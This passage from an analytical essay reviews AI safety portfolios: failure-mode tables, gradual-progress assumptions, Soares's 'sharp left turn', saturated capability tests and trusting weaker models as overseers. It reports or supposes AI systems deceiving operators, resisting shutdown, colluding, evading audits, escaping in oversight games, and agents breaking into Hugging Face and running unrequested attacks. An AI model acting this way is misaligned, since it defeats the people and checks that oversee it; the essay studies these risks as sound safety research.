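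On the marks alone, Scientist AI and representation engineering would be a better pair than debate and representation engineering, because they share no weaknesses. But some methods may not combine. Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalisation and interpretability combine easily, but debate and iterated amplification assume that a model acquires its capabilities and its alignment in the same process, and Scientist AI needs a new kind of training. If a developer can't use two methods on the same model, the second can't catch what the first misses, though the developer could still keep one in reserve as a hedge.

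### Checking the scores

The asterisks matter because a reviewer who copies only the table will get a different result from one who reads the argument.

Dung and Mai's table marks Scientist AI "unclear" on capability growth, but in the text they call this a failure mode, because goals might emerge in any sufficiently capable system and even a superintelligent chatbot without goals could manipulate people or serve a malicious user. For iterated amplification, the table shows no weakness to early deception or collusion, but in the text they warn that AI systems working on separate parts of a task may be prone to both. Elsewhere they name only debate and Scientist AI as exceptions to the problem of early deception, so the table's entry for deception is probably the mistake.

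For representation engineering, the table matches the main analysis, which lists dangerous generalisation as a key weakness because training on a model's internals may teach it to deceive more effectively. But when the closing discussion compares the method's weaknesses with those of debate, it lists only early deception for representation engineering. The July 2026 proceedings version keeps all these disagreements.

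Scoring from the method-by-method text raises the total from 27 weaknesses to 30. Capability growth and early deception then affect five methods each, and collusion affects four. The finding about the three cheap methods still holds, but the case for iterated amplification weakens. Dung and Mai recommend it for having among the fewest failure modes, and its count rises from two to four.

A bigger problem with the column for capability growth is that it combines two conditions. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation fail if capabilities jump, because the supervising model is then too far behind the new one. Human feedback and debate fail if capabilities get very high, however slowly they get there. Dung and Mai say that the speed of progress is not especially relevant to human feedback, and they compare a person judging a debate between superintelligent systems to a gorilla judging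 one between people. So gradual progress would remove this weakness from only two of the four methods, and the other two would fail later.

### What the marks leave out

Each cell is a yes, a no or an "unclear". A method that would almost certainly fail in some condition gets the same mark as one that merely might. The table also has no weights, so a method with two weaknesses could be riskier than one with five if its two conditions are much more likely to occur. (Turning the scores into probabilities requires further assumptions.)

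The marks are Dung and Mai's judgements, informed by the literature, rather than experimental results. They call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain" and offer it as a proof of concept. Some evidence on how well this kind of judgement works comes from hospitals, which use a related exercise called failure mode and effects analysis. A team lists what could go wrong in a procedure and scores each item. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compares the lists that two hospital teams made for two antibiotics with three years of incident reports. Of the 22 relevant incidents, nine were of kinds that neither team had listed. Seven of those nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure.

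Twenty-two reports is a small sample, and staff don't report everything. But people who knew the work had overlooked the possibility that a patient might not get the drug. Dung and Mai's table likewise has no column for a safeguard that isn't running, even though Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off on its human feedback platforms for almost a year.

The rows come from the whole field rather than one company, and they give equal space to methods that companies have supported very unequally. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put 31 in a category that covers five of Dung and Mai's seven methods, including human feedback and iterated amplification. Only two concerned safety by design, the category that would include Scientist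 AI. None was specifically about the safety of interacting AI systems, where research on collusion would fit. The count is old and leaves out unpublished work, so it doesn't reliably describe the companies today, but it is a reason not to treat the rows as equal.

Dung and Mai also left out evaluations and monitoring, which they consider promising parts of defence in depth. Most of the bumpers Anthropic's researcher described are evaluations or monitoring, so the table may make a developer's whole portfolio look more correlated than it is.

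Scoring one cell at a time also hides links between weaknesses. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) studies MONA, a training method that reduces one form of reward hacking, in which a model games its reward over several steps. This protection depends on the quality of an overseer's approval, so MONA addresses one failure mode but is vulnerable to another. Debate has a similar problem, because it exposes deception only if the debaters don't collude. If models are both deceptive and willing to collude, the deception may defeat representation engineering while the collusion defeats debate. Both methods would then fail, even though the table shows one of them surviving in each column.

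### An adversary that can line up the holes

A bad coincidence of this kind might be rare if failures happened by accident. A misaligned model could bring it about on purpose.

*AI safety mindset* compares AI safety with computer security, where defenders face intelligent adversaries who look for any flaw. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, argues that such an adversary can probe every layer of defense and attack each at its weakest point. A capable enough adversary may get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort, so one very secure layer would be better. He gives the example of a state-level hacker, whom no number of consumer-grade firewalls and antivirus programs will keep out. Adding layers can even reduce security, because they interact in ways that are harder to check and give an attacker more to exploit.

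It is worth studying whether failures are correlated, although some critics see no point because a clever enough adversary will make them coincide anyway. Several of the failure modes need no adversary. For example, a company can refuse to accept a safety tax, or people can lose the ability to judge a model's work, without any model planning it. An adversary can also combine only weaknesses that exist. OscarD himself thinks that layers with largely uncorrelated failures could still be very useful, even if each has only a small chance of stopping an attack or just makes it harder.

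The objection is right about how to read the table, however, when the threat is a capable model with its own aims. Two methods that share no column are independent against accidents, but they are independent against such a model only if there is also no single plan it could use to defeat both.

The usual reply is that the model doesn't know every safeguard it faces and can't easily find out, because probing an unknown safeguard may set off an alarm. Some safeguards also restrict the computing power or time a model could use to defeat the others. This is a good reply if the model has limited ability and the company keeps its safety methods secret. It gets weaker as companies publish those methods, because later models may read them in training. It also gets weaker as companies use models to build and run the safeguards, as Anthropic does for much of its alignment assessment.

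Secrecy also doesn't address the problem, noted in the bumpers essay, that repeated retraining favours models which don't set off the alarms. A developer can reserve some tests for a final check, but each time a model fails one and the developer retrains in response, that test becomes a little less independent too.

### A table for one developer

To adapt the table, a reviewer replaces the rows with the developer's actual bets, including its audits and monitoring, and scores each bet as the developer uses it, because the use can change the score. Dung and Mai marked Scientist AI "unclear" on collusion because the problem arises if the system supervises another AI. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes that arrangement, but adds ordinary software controls and independent checks, and sends the findings to a person or an outside control by a separate path. A colluding supervisor would still have to get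 past controls that have no aims of their own.

The table needs two columns for capability growth, one for jumps and one for very high capability. It can leave out the safety tax, because with a single company the reviewer can check directly whether it has committed the resources the method needs. Scoring each cell as "holds", "weakened", "fails" or "unknown" keeps more information than a yes or no.

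A first draft for four of Anthropic's bets might look like this. The marks for AI feedback follow Dung and Mai, and the others are provisional judgements that another reviewer could dispute.

| Bet | Capability jump | Very high capability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on AI feedback | fails | unknown | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
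| Reading internals, without training on the results | holds | unknown | weakened | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Behavioural audits before release | weakened | fails | weakened | weakened | holds | weakened | weakened |
| Monitoring after release | weakened | weakened | weakened | weakened | holds | weakened | holds |

The score for reading a model's internals is "unknown" at very high capability because the sources disagree. Dung and Mai expect representation engineering to work at any level of capability, whereas the bumpers essay predicts that substantially superhuman models will start evading audits. The scores in this row also depend on how Anthropic uses the method. Collusion is not a problem if people read the internals, but it may be if another model does. If Anthropic retrains a model whenever its internals look bad, dangerous generalisation becomes a weakness again.

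Audits and monitoring help considerably with emergent misalignment, which tends to show up across many subjects and so should be fairly easy to notice. They help less with early deception. No bet in the draft fully protects against early deception or works at very high capability, so those are the columns to press the company about.

Two people should score the table separately before they compare scores, because a group discussion can hide how much they disagreed. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British radiotherapy centre scored 34 possible failures on ten-point scales. For half of the failures, their scores for severity, frequency or ease of detection differed by more than five points. *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* found that a group from several institutions agreed on what each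 failure meant but not on every score, and had more trouble with detection than with severity or frequency. People scoring AI safety methods will probably have the same trouble with deception, because that score depends on whether anyone would notice it.

Reviewers should leave a disputed cell marked as disputed, with both reasons beside it. They should also not multiply the marks into a single score. Shebl and colleagues explain that ranks only give an order, so a four is worse than a two but not necessarily twice as bad, and the product of several ranks has no clear meaning.

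## Testing the first shared condition: gradual progress

People who predict a "slow takeoff" for AI may mean that progress will be slow by the calendar, with months or years between one level of capability and the next. Or they may mean that progress will be continuous in its inputs, so that a modest increase in computing power, data or research effort brings only a modest increase in capability.

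Whether progress is continuous doesn't depend on how fast it is. Suppose each doubling of inputs moves AI up one step in capability. If inputs double once a year, AI climbs one step a year. If AI systems take over the research and inputs double every week, AI climbs 52 steps in a year, but progress is just as continuous because each doubling still moves AI up only one step. Progress would be discontinuous if inputs grew slowly for years and then a single doubling moved AI up ten steps.

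Google DeepMind says it relies only on continuity in inputs. Shah and colleagues infer from continuity that the company can test its methods step by step and find flaws that appear only as models improve. They also infer that the methods need to work only for capabilities that could plausibly arise over "the next several scales" of training, so the company can leave the problems of far more powerful AI for later.

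The condition of gradual progress doesn't require perfectly smooth progress. It allows sudden improvements as long as no model goes from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single step. Surprises must also be rare enough that the company can mount an emergency response to each one. And each surprise must affect only a narrow skill, since a model that suddenly gets better at one thing probably still lacks something else that a harmful plan needs.

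In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Albanie, who worked mostly on the approach's assumptions, told Filan that if progress sped up, DeepMind would repeat its tests and reassess the risks at ever shorter intervals. Filan asked about milestones that came every three days and then every day and a half, too fast for the company's staff. Albanie agreed that AI systems would then have to do much of the safety research, and said that progress would have to stop if the company couldn't become confident enough in that arrangement. He described the current plan as a slightly more diversified portfolio that would "collapse or concentrate" depending on how AI developed.

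So Google DeepMind can do without slow progress only if it has either AI researchers it can trust with its safety work or the will to stop when competitors may not. Dickens's list already covers the first, and a reviewer should add the will to stop. Fast progress also narrows the portfolio, because several bets come to depend on automated safety research.

OpenAI's approach depends more directly on how much time progress takes. It releases models in stages partly to "give society time to adapt", and it sees the steady growth in their usefulness over the years as an advantage for safety. If the same series of models arrived within two weeks, progress could still be continuous in inputs, but society would have almost no time to adapt.

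### The case for continuity

Shah and colleagues argue for continuity partly on the grounds that thousands of people work on AI and split the problem into many smaller ones. If AI needs a solution to every one of these, a breakthrough in one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If some solutions can replace others, overall progress is a sum of many partly independent contributions, and such a sum seldom jumps.

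This is the usual argument for holding a portfolio, applied to capabilities. It has the same weakness, since a single discovery that helped with many of the smaller problems at once would produce a jump in capabilities. Shah and colleagues consider a radically better training method of this kind unlikely but don't rule it out.

Shah and colleagues also cite evidence from test scores. Owen (2024) predicted models' combined scores on broad tests across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues predicted a larger model's average score on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of its computing power. Performance on single tasks is harder to predict, but when Shah and colleagues searched for cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90 per cent correct, they found only a few. Their two examples are GPT-3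 on a set of maths word problems and GPT-4 on a task whose designers chose it because language models did badly at it. In both cases, computing power had risen roughly tenfold or more, so models of intermediate size might have shown a smoother rise.

This evidence makes very large general jumps look unlikely, but it doesn't justify narrow safety margins. With a 20-point error, a developer that prepared for a score of 50 could get a model that scores 70.

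Some apparent jumps come from the way researchers score a task. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model must get all of them right. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the task about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). At 99 per cent a step, it completes the task about 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰). The same improvement looks modest when researchers measure single steps and large when they measure whole tasks. Shah and colleagues point out that the whole-task measure is often the one people care about. For example, a burglar who can open only nine of the ten doors to a vault gets nothing.

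They also warn that many studies of sudden gains vary only the model's size, not the software around it. Better software or prompting can make an existing model more capable at little cost. If someone outside the company discovers such an improvement, users could suddenly have capabilities that no safety test covered.

### What a jump would do to each bet

Trial-and-error correction is probably the bet that depends most on gradual progress. Anthropic's bumpers (repeated audits and retraining) and OpenAI's practice of learning from each release both need failures that are serious enough to notice but mild enough to recover from. Gradual progress produces such failures. But if a developer goes in one training run from a model too weak to fool the audits to one that can fool them and do irreversible damage, it never gets a failure it can learn from.

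Oversight by a weaker model suffers too, as Dung and Mai's scoring indicated, because the supervisor falls too far behind the model it oversees. Debate partly avoids this, since a developer can use two copies of the new model, but the person judging them is no more capable than before. The record so far offers limited reassurance. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that people can still understand what current models are doing by reviewing it directly, so nobody has yet had to oversee a model whose behavior they can't understand this way.

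Interpretability researchers fit many of their tools to a particular model, for example by learning which pattern of its internal activity goes with which concept. They can refit the tools to a successor that uses similar concepts. After a capability jump, they may have less time to do this, and the new model may use concepts that nobody has labelled. The draft table for Anthropic marked interpretability as "holds" under such a jump, but "weakened" would be safer unless Anthropic can show that its tools carry over between very different models.

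Capability thresholds work by giving a company advance warning. Google DeepMind prepares its safeguards based on a forecast of when a model will reach a dangerous level of skill, for example at cyberattacks. If a model passes the threshold much earlier than forecast, the safeguards may not exist yet. The company can still refuse to release the model, which helps against misuse by customers. It helps less with a misaligned model, which could do damage inside the company during training or testing.

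Some bets would survive a sudden jump in capability better than others. Protecting a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from thieves and limiting who can use the model don't require several rounds of practice on slightly weaker models, though a model that is good enough at hacking could still defeat the security. Policy work could also survive, and might even become more persuasive, but governments would have less time to act on it.

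Research that seeks guarantees for AI of any capability, such as work using formal mathematical methods, is in principle the least exposed to a sudden jump in capability, though possibly none of it will be finished in time. Shah and colleagues consider this research worth funding but concentrate on methods that fit current training. They justify their focus on foreseeable risks by assuming that progress will be continuous. They therefore chose their bets partly on assumptions that also make the bets vulnerable, and a jump could make the chosen methods fail together.

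### Soares's sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that a single transition, which he called the "sharp left turn," could make most alignment methods fail at once. He also proposed a mechanism for it.

He expects that some AI will eventually master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its most skilled feats, much as people reached the moon without evolving to build rockets. He thinks capabilities can spread this way because accurate thinking has a simple common structure, which an AI can learn from many kinds of training and apply in new fields.

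Soares argues that goals have no comparable structure. A system can reason well in pursuit of almost any goal, so when it meets situations unlike its training, nothing draws its goals towards what the developer wanted. His main analogy is evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes and gave them hunger and sexual desire as means to that end. When people became able to understand that end, they didn't adopt it as their own goal, but kept the desires and invented contraception.

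Better reasoning would also undermine some of the developer's training. A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down, since it can't pursue the goal afterwards. Soares imagined a company that trains its AI to follow instructions, accept shutdown and answer moral questions, and finds that all of this works. Then the AI's capabilities extend far beyond its training, and it starts to resist shutdown and deceive its operators, with nothing in the earlier results to warn the company.

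In a second post that year, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares applied this argument to other researchers' plans. He wrote much of it as imaginary conversations and warned that he was probably misrepresenting some of the plans. His objections were:

- **Truthfulness.** A developer could train an AI to be truthful and then ask whether it was plotting anything. But the plan doesn't explain how the truthfulness would survive the transition.
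- **Eliciting latent knowledge.** A developer trains a second system to report what the first one knows. The reports may become useless when the first system invents new concepts. If the second system becomes capable enough to follow them, the developer has to keep it honest through a similar transition.
- **Correction by further training.** This assumes that an AI's abilities come from training. If the AI works out much of what it knows for itself, as people developed technology through culture and not through their genes, training may no longer be a quick way to correct it.
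- **Interpretability.** The tools would have to keep working on an AI's most difficult concepts and provide enough understanding to redirect it. Soares wanted more of this research but doubted that it would get that far.

These plans use quite different techniques, but on his account they all depend on no such transition occurring. He wrote that if people were pursuing a hundred "pretty-uncorrelated agendas" aimed at the central problem, the odds of success might be good even though he doubted each one. He complained that most of the field was working on something else.

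### Replies to Soares

One reply disputes the comparison with evolution. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, describes Quintin Pope's version, in which humans pulled away from other animals partly because they could pass on far more of what they learnt. Language models already absorb huge amounts of human knowledge, so Pope argues that AI has no similar leap left to make. The review answers that people also judge which ideas make sense and build on the good ones, for centuries if necessary. It argues that publicly available models didn't yet do this to any significant degree, and that a model that learnt to could go far beyond what people know.

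This answer allows for a large change but doesn't show that it would be sudden. Models could get better at judging and accumulating ideas gradually, over many versions, and researchers could test each version.

Another reply is that developers, unlike evolution, can look for bad goals during training and change the training when they find them. Soares accepted that foresight gives people a better chance than natural selection had, but he didn't think current proposals used it well enough. According to the review, the dispute is partly about supervision, because an AI that learns autonomously has more opportunity to drift from its training than one that people keep correcting. If so, the risk depends partly on how much autonomy a developer chooses to give its models.

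A third dispute concerns how much Soares has to prove. In a discussion at *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a critic of the 2025 book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that it needs to show that current techniques must fail, but only gives reasons why they might. The same critic accepts that the chance of disaster is unacceptably high. That concession is enough for a reviewer of a portfolio, because even a cause that might not occur creates a correlation between the bets if it would defeat most of them when it did.

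The main weakness of Soares's argument is that it is hard to test in time. He expected models to do better and better on measures of alignment before the transition, so good results wouldn't count against his view. He called this an "inconvenient property" of the view and named two things that could change his mind: a technical understanding of intelligence, or models passing certain levels of capability without the transition. He couldn't specify those levels in advance.

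There is some evidence that alignment training can cover fewer situations than a model's capabilities do. Pachocki illustrated such gaps with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face against the spirit of their training. But that was a failure of particular behaviours, which the company could study afterwards, and Soares predicted a much wider collapse. Reviewers can use his scenario without deciding whether he is right, by asking which of a developer's bets would still work in it and whether the developer has named any.

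### Mowshowitz on Google and OpenAI

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz examined each of Google DeepMind's assumptions in *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*. He accepted all of them except continuity, which he called "scary as all hell". He accepted that the current paradigm would continue, but was less sure of it than the company was.

He thought that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had already looked like fairly discontinuous jumps from the outside, and he expected more once AI helped to improve AI. These examples are weaker evidence of discontinuity when progress is measured relative to inputs, because GPT-4 took about ten times as much computing power as its predecessor, by the estimates Shah and colleagues use. Google's side has also said that its approach should handle bigger jumps than these.

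His criticism of the limits is harder to answer. Google DeepMind can tolerate jumps that aren't too large, frequent or general, but it hasn't specified those limits or how heavily it relies on them. He also pointed out that capabilities that improve smoothly can produce abrupt changes in behaviour, because a strategy may become worth trying only once a model is good enough to carry it out.

Mowshowitz was content for the company to plan mainly for continuous progress, but also wanted a rougher plan for a sudden jump. Somebody needs the authority to raise the alarm, and the company has to decide beforehand how it will respond, because there will be strong pressure not to stop. Such a plan would add some of the breadth that Dickens wanted.

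Elsewhere in the document, he also identified the assumption that dangerous capabilities will appear first in leading models from centralised developers. If these capabilities came instead from combining parts that anyone could reproduce, safeguards on any one part would achieve little, because an attacker could rebuild that part without them.

*On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), identified three assumptions in OpenAI's statement. Two are implicit. The first is that AI will remain a tool under human direction, and the second is that ordinary economic life will continue, with people keeping their property and basic rights. Mowshowitz doubted both because he expected competition to push companies to give AI more autonomy. The third, which OpenAI states openly, is that progress will be continuous. He listed o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and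 the company's Deep Research tool among the later candidates for a jump.

These examples are stronger evidence against OpenAI's approach than against Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI relies on what it learns from each model to handle the next. OpenAI describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones. Mowshowitz supported releasing models in stages for now, provided a company uses the releases partly to work out when to stop.

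He also explained why a jump in capability could be worse than a series of separate failures. Safety methods may stop working at the same time as their failure becomes more dangerous, because higher capability is a key cause of both.

### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

The broadest recent measure shows fast but steady progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one score. GPT-5 had the best score in August 2025, at 150. The best score in September 2026 was 167, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). That is a rise of about 16 points a year, slightly above the 14 or 15 that Epoch estimates for the trend since 2024. However, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, also by Epoch AI, found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before.

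Narrower measures have moved more abruptly. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that models were above the earlier trend on its cyber tasks. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that an early version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters off, completed an attack that nobody had requested in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures depend on both a model's ability to attack and its tendency to try, so they don't show which of the two changed more.

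The sharpest rise was on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts an AI in unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. The best leading model scored about half a per cent when *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) introduced the test. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent on 24 July. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026).

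On the standard software, models didn't go from incapable to reliable in one step, so the results don't clearly break the limit that Shah and colleagues set. But the gap between Astra's two scores illustrates their warning about the software around a model. A developer that planned its safeguards around the lower score would have underestimated what the same model could do on the same day.

Together, the index and the narrower tests fit Google DeepMind's prediction that general capability rises smoothly while particular skills sometimes leap. But they don't confirm it, because they track capability over time, and the company relies on capability rising smoothly with inputs such as computing power and research effort. A rise above the trend over time could be continuous if a developer had doubled its research effort by using AI, but a jump if its inputs had barely grown. Outsiders often don't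 know how much computing power a model took, let alone how much AI labour went into it, so a reviewer should ask the developer to plot its models' scores against both.

### When the measuring tools reach their limits

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes and found that models' horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent, and later estimates put the doubling time at about four months. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

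METR could establish only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) explains that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. In June, METR described its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. The horizon may have continued on trend, jumped or levelled off, and METR's tasks can't reliably show which.

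Other tests have the same problem as METR's. Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated by August 2026, and scores on one version of ARC-AGI-3 were almost at the maximum six months after its release. A saturated test gives much the same result whether a model has improved slightly or enormously.

Several bets then lose their warning together because they all depend on measuring what models can do, though they may have little else in common. A company that uses thresholds can't tell how far past one a model has gone. A team that supervises new models with old ones can't tell how wide the capability gap has become, and auditors can't tell whether a model is now capable enough to fool them. Albanie's plan to test more often as progress speeds up depends on very careful measurement of how well models do research, which Anthropic's saturated tests were meant to provide.

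The danger and the loss of warning also have a common cause. A jump in capability creates the danger and pushes models past the top of the tests at the same time, just as the Fukushima flood knocked out both the generators and the systems for monitoring the reactors. Releasing a model can partly make up for this, since Shah and colleagues expect users to discover capabilities that the company missed. But that discovery comes too late if nobody should have had access to the capability.

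Building harder tests helps only for a limited time. If horizons double every four months, tasks of up to 64 hours would extend METR's range by only two doublings, or eight months. Somebody would also have to write those tasks and establish how long each takes a skilled person, which could be more than a working week.

For each bet that needs gradual progress, a reviewer should record which test would reveal a jump, the highest result that test can measure reliably, and when models are likely to reach that limit. If two bets rely on the same test, the reviewer should list it in the table as a shared dependency. The developer should also commit in advance to treating a dangerous capability threshold as crossed once models reach the limit of the test for it. This would sometimes lead the developer to add safeguards earlier than necessary, but it would prevent the developer from mistaking a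 saturated test for evidence that no jump had occurred.

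## Testing the second shared condition: weaker models that can be trusted

When people can't check everything a new model does, a developer usually uses its existing models to help. For Anthropic, these are other versions of Claude. Anthropic's bumpers essay combines several such uses in one plan, in which models rate answers during training and automated researchers later take on much of the safety work.

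Suppose no Claude model noticed when an AI exceeded its permissions to finish a task. The table shows how this shared blind spot would affect five jobs from supposedly separate bets.

| Job a Claude model does | Bet | Effect of the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Rates answers during training | AI feedback | Gives high marks for exceeding permissions |
| Helps people judge a new model's work | Scalable oversight | Doesn't point the problem out to them |
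| Tests the new model and reads the results | Audits before release | Reports nothing wrong |
| Labels features inside the new model | Interpretability | Calls the relevant feature "persistence" |
| Writes the code for experiments | All of them | Leaves the problem out of the tests |

All four bets would miss the problem, and their agreement would look like strong evidence that the new model was safe. Anthropic also uses people and ordinary software tests, so its real exposure is smaller. A reviewer should still record which model does each job and mark any model used by several bets as a shared dependency.

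### What "trusted" means

A developer that calls a helper model trusted may mean any of three things:

- **It is not misaligned.** The helper has no aims of its own that would lead it to mislead the developer.
- **It is able enough.** The helper can do the task, such as finding a fault in a long program.
- **It is wrong in different places.** The helper's mistakes don't coincide with those of the model it checks.

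Each can fail without the others. A proofreader might want the book to do badly, or might not know the language well enough. Or she might be honest and skilled but have learnt the same wrong spelling from the same textbook as the author.

It is hard to find a helper model that can be trusted, can check a stronger model well, and makes different mistakes from it. Developers trust older models partly because they are too weak to carry out a complicated deception, but the same weakness makes them worse at checking a stronger model. A developer that chooses a more capable helper has less reason to assume that the helper couldn't deceive it, and the helper may also make more of the same mistakes as the new model.

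### How far behind can the helper be?

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an encouraging early experiment at Anthropic. People who could consult an unreliable chatbot while answering difficult questions did substantially better than the chatbot alone, and better than they did without it. So an unreliable helper can still be useful if the person using it can tell some of its good advice from its bad.

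Weak-to-strong generalisation, which Burns and colleagues tested in 2023, removes the person and leaves the weaker model to supervise alone. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repeated their experiment with 12 pairs of openly available models on 15 language tasks. The supervisors had one to three billion parameters, or weights, and the stronger models they trained (the students) had seven to nine billion. Average accuracy was:

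- 75.1 per cent for the students at the start;
- 79.2 per cent for the supervisors, which had already trained on the task;
- 82.5 per cent for the students after training on the supervisors' labels;
- 86.3 per cent for the students if they trained on the correct answers instead.

The students therefore recovered a little under half of the gap between their supervisors' score and the result with correct answers (3.3 of 7.1 points), a real gain from imperfect supervision. But these supervisors were weak mainly in being smaller, since they started out better at the tasks than their students. The students also had no reason to resist the training or exploit errors in it.

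*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested helpers in four games against models instructed to beat them. It calls the helper the Guard and its opponent the Houdini. In Mafia, players try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, the Guard looks for a deliberate fault in a program, and in Wargames it tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company.

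They measured skill with Elo ratings, the system chess players use. If the Guard has rating G and the Houdini has rating H, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give each side an even chance of winning. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9 per cent of games. But a model's rating in one of these games can differ from its rating for general ability, so Engels and colleagues estimated how skill in each role rises with general ability.

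They then calculated how well bootstrapping would work with a chain of overseers, each slightly stronger than the last. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, with the best number of steps, the estimated chances of success were 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 51.7 per cent for Debate, 10.0 per cent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent for Wargames. The Debate figure is the highest but the least impressive, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

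These rates would be unacceptable in real oversight, but they don't predict how well it will work. The games were simple, and the models, which date from early 2025 or before, were playing assigned roles. In Backdoor Code, the more capable Houdinis were more likely to write a fault that worked, but no better at hiding a working one from the Guard. In the other three games, the Guards' skill rose faster with general ability than the Houdinis' did, which is a good sign for a developer that keeps its helpers up to date.

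Engels and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of success at each step as if the steps were independent, which they list as a limitation. If the steps are dependent, the true probability that the whole chain succeeds could be higher or lower. If every step requires the same skill from the overseer, a chain that succeeds at the first step is likely to succeed at the rest. But if the first overseer fails to catch a misaligned model, that model becomes the next overseer, and its reports of success can't be relied on.

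### When the helper makes the same mistakes

A checker that is wrong as often as the model it checks can still be useful, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose the model and the checker are each right 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1 per cent of questions, so the checker will share only a tenth of the model's errors.

One way to measure the overlap is to count how often the two are both right or both wrong, and compare this with what chance would produce:

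similarity = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match).

For this pair, the expected match is 82 per cent (81 per cent both right and 1 per cent both wrong). If they actually match on 91 per cent of questions, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. With each one's accuracy unchanged, they are then both wrong on 5.5 per cent of questions, so the checker shares more than half of the model's errors.

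Goel and colleagues refined this measure to distinguish between different wrong answers and account for each model's confidence. They had nine models judge 39 others' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for those models' actual accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a much larger Llama model 67 per cent correct. On a multiple-choice version of the questions with known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

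Similarity also reduced the benefit of weak supervision. In the training experiments, students gained most on tasks where they and their supervisors made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, and was still −0.35 after Goel and colleagues controlled for the gap in accuracy. A student can learn more from a supervisor that knows different things than from one that shares its errors and mostly confirms them.

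A larger survey found that this overlap is common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and 349 models on about 12,000. In the smaller group, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the larger group, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

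Comparing agreement with random choice makes it easy to call errors correlated. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two students who had never met would agree more often than chance predicts. And if the answer key has mistakes, good models will agree on correct answers that it marks wrong. But neither problem explains why models from the same company agree more on wrong answers. In the larger group, coming from the same company raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and having the same architecture raised it by about 8.

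In the smaller group, which included more commercial models, sharing a company added only about 2 points, while each standard deviation of extra accuracy added about 5. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with accuracy among 130 models, even though they compared only models from different developers. So using another company's model as a checker probably helps, but less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, and they knew of no public link between the two.

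All of this evidence concerns exam questions and, in Kim and colleagues' work, ratings of job applicants' CVs. It doesn't establish that models share blind spots about deception or unsafe behaviour, which would matter more. Goel and colleagues mention a case closer to safety. Researchers had proposed unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, as a complement to training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Later work found that the two functioned in similar ways, so together they may offer less protection than their descriptions imply.

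### Traits that pass between related models

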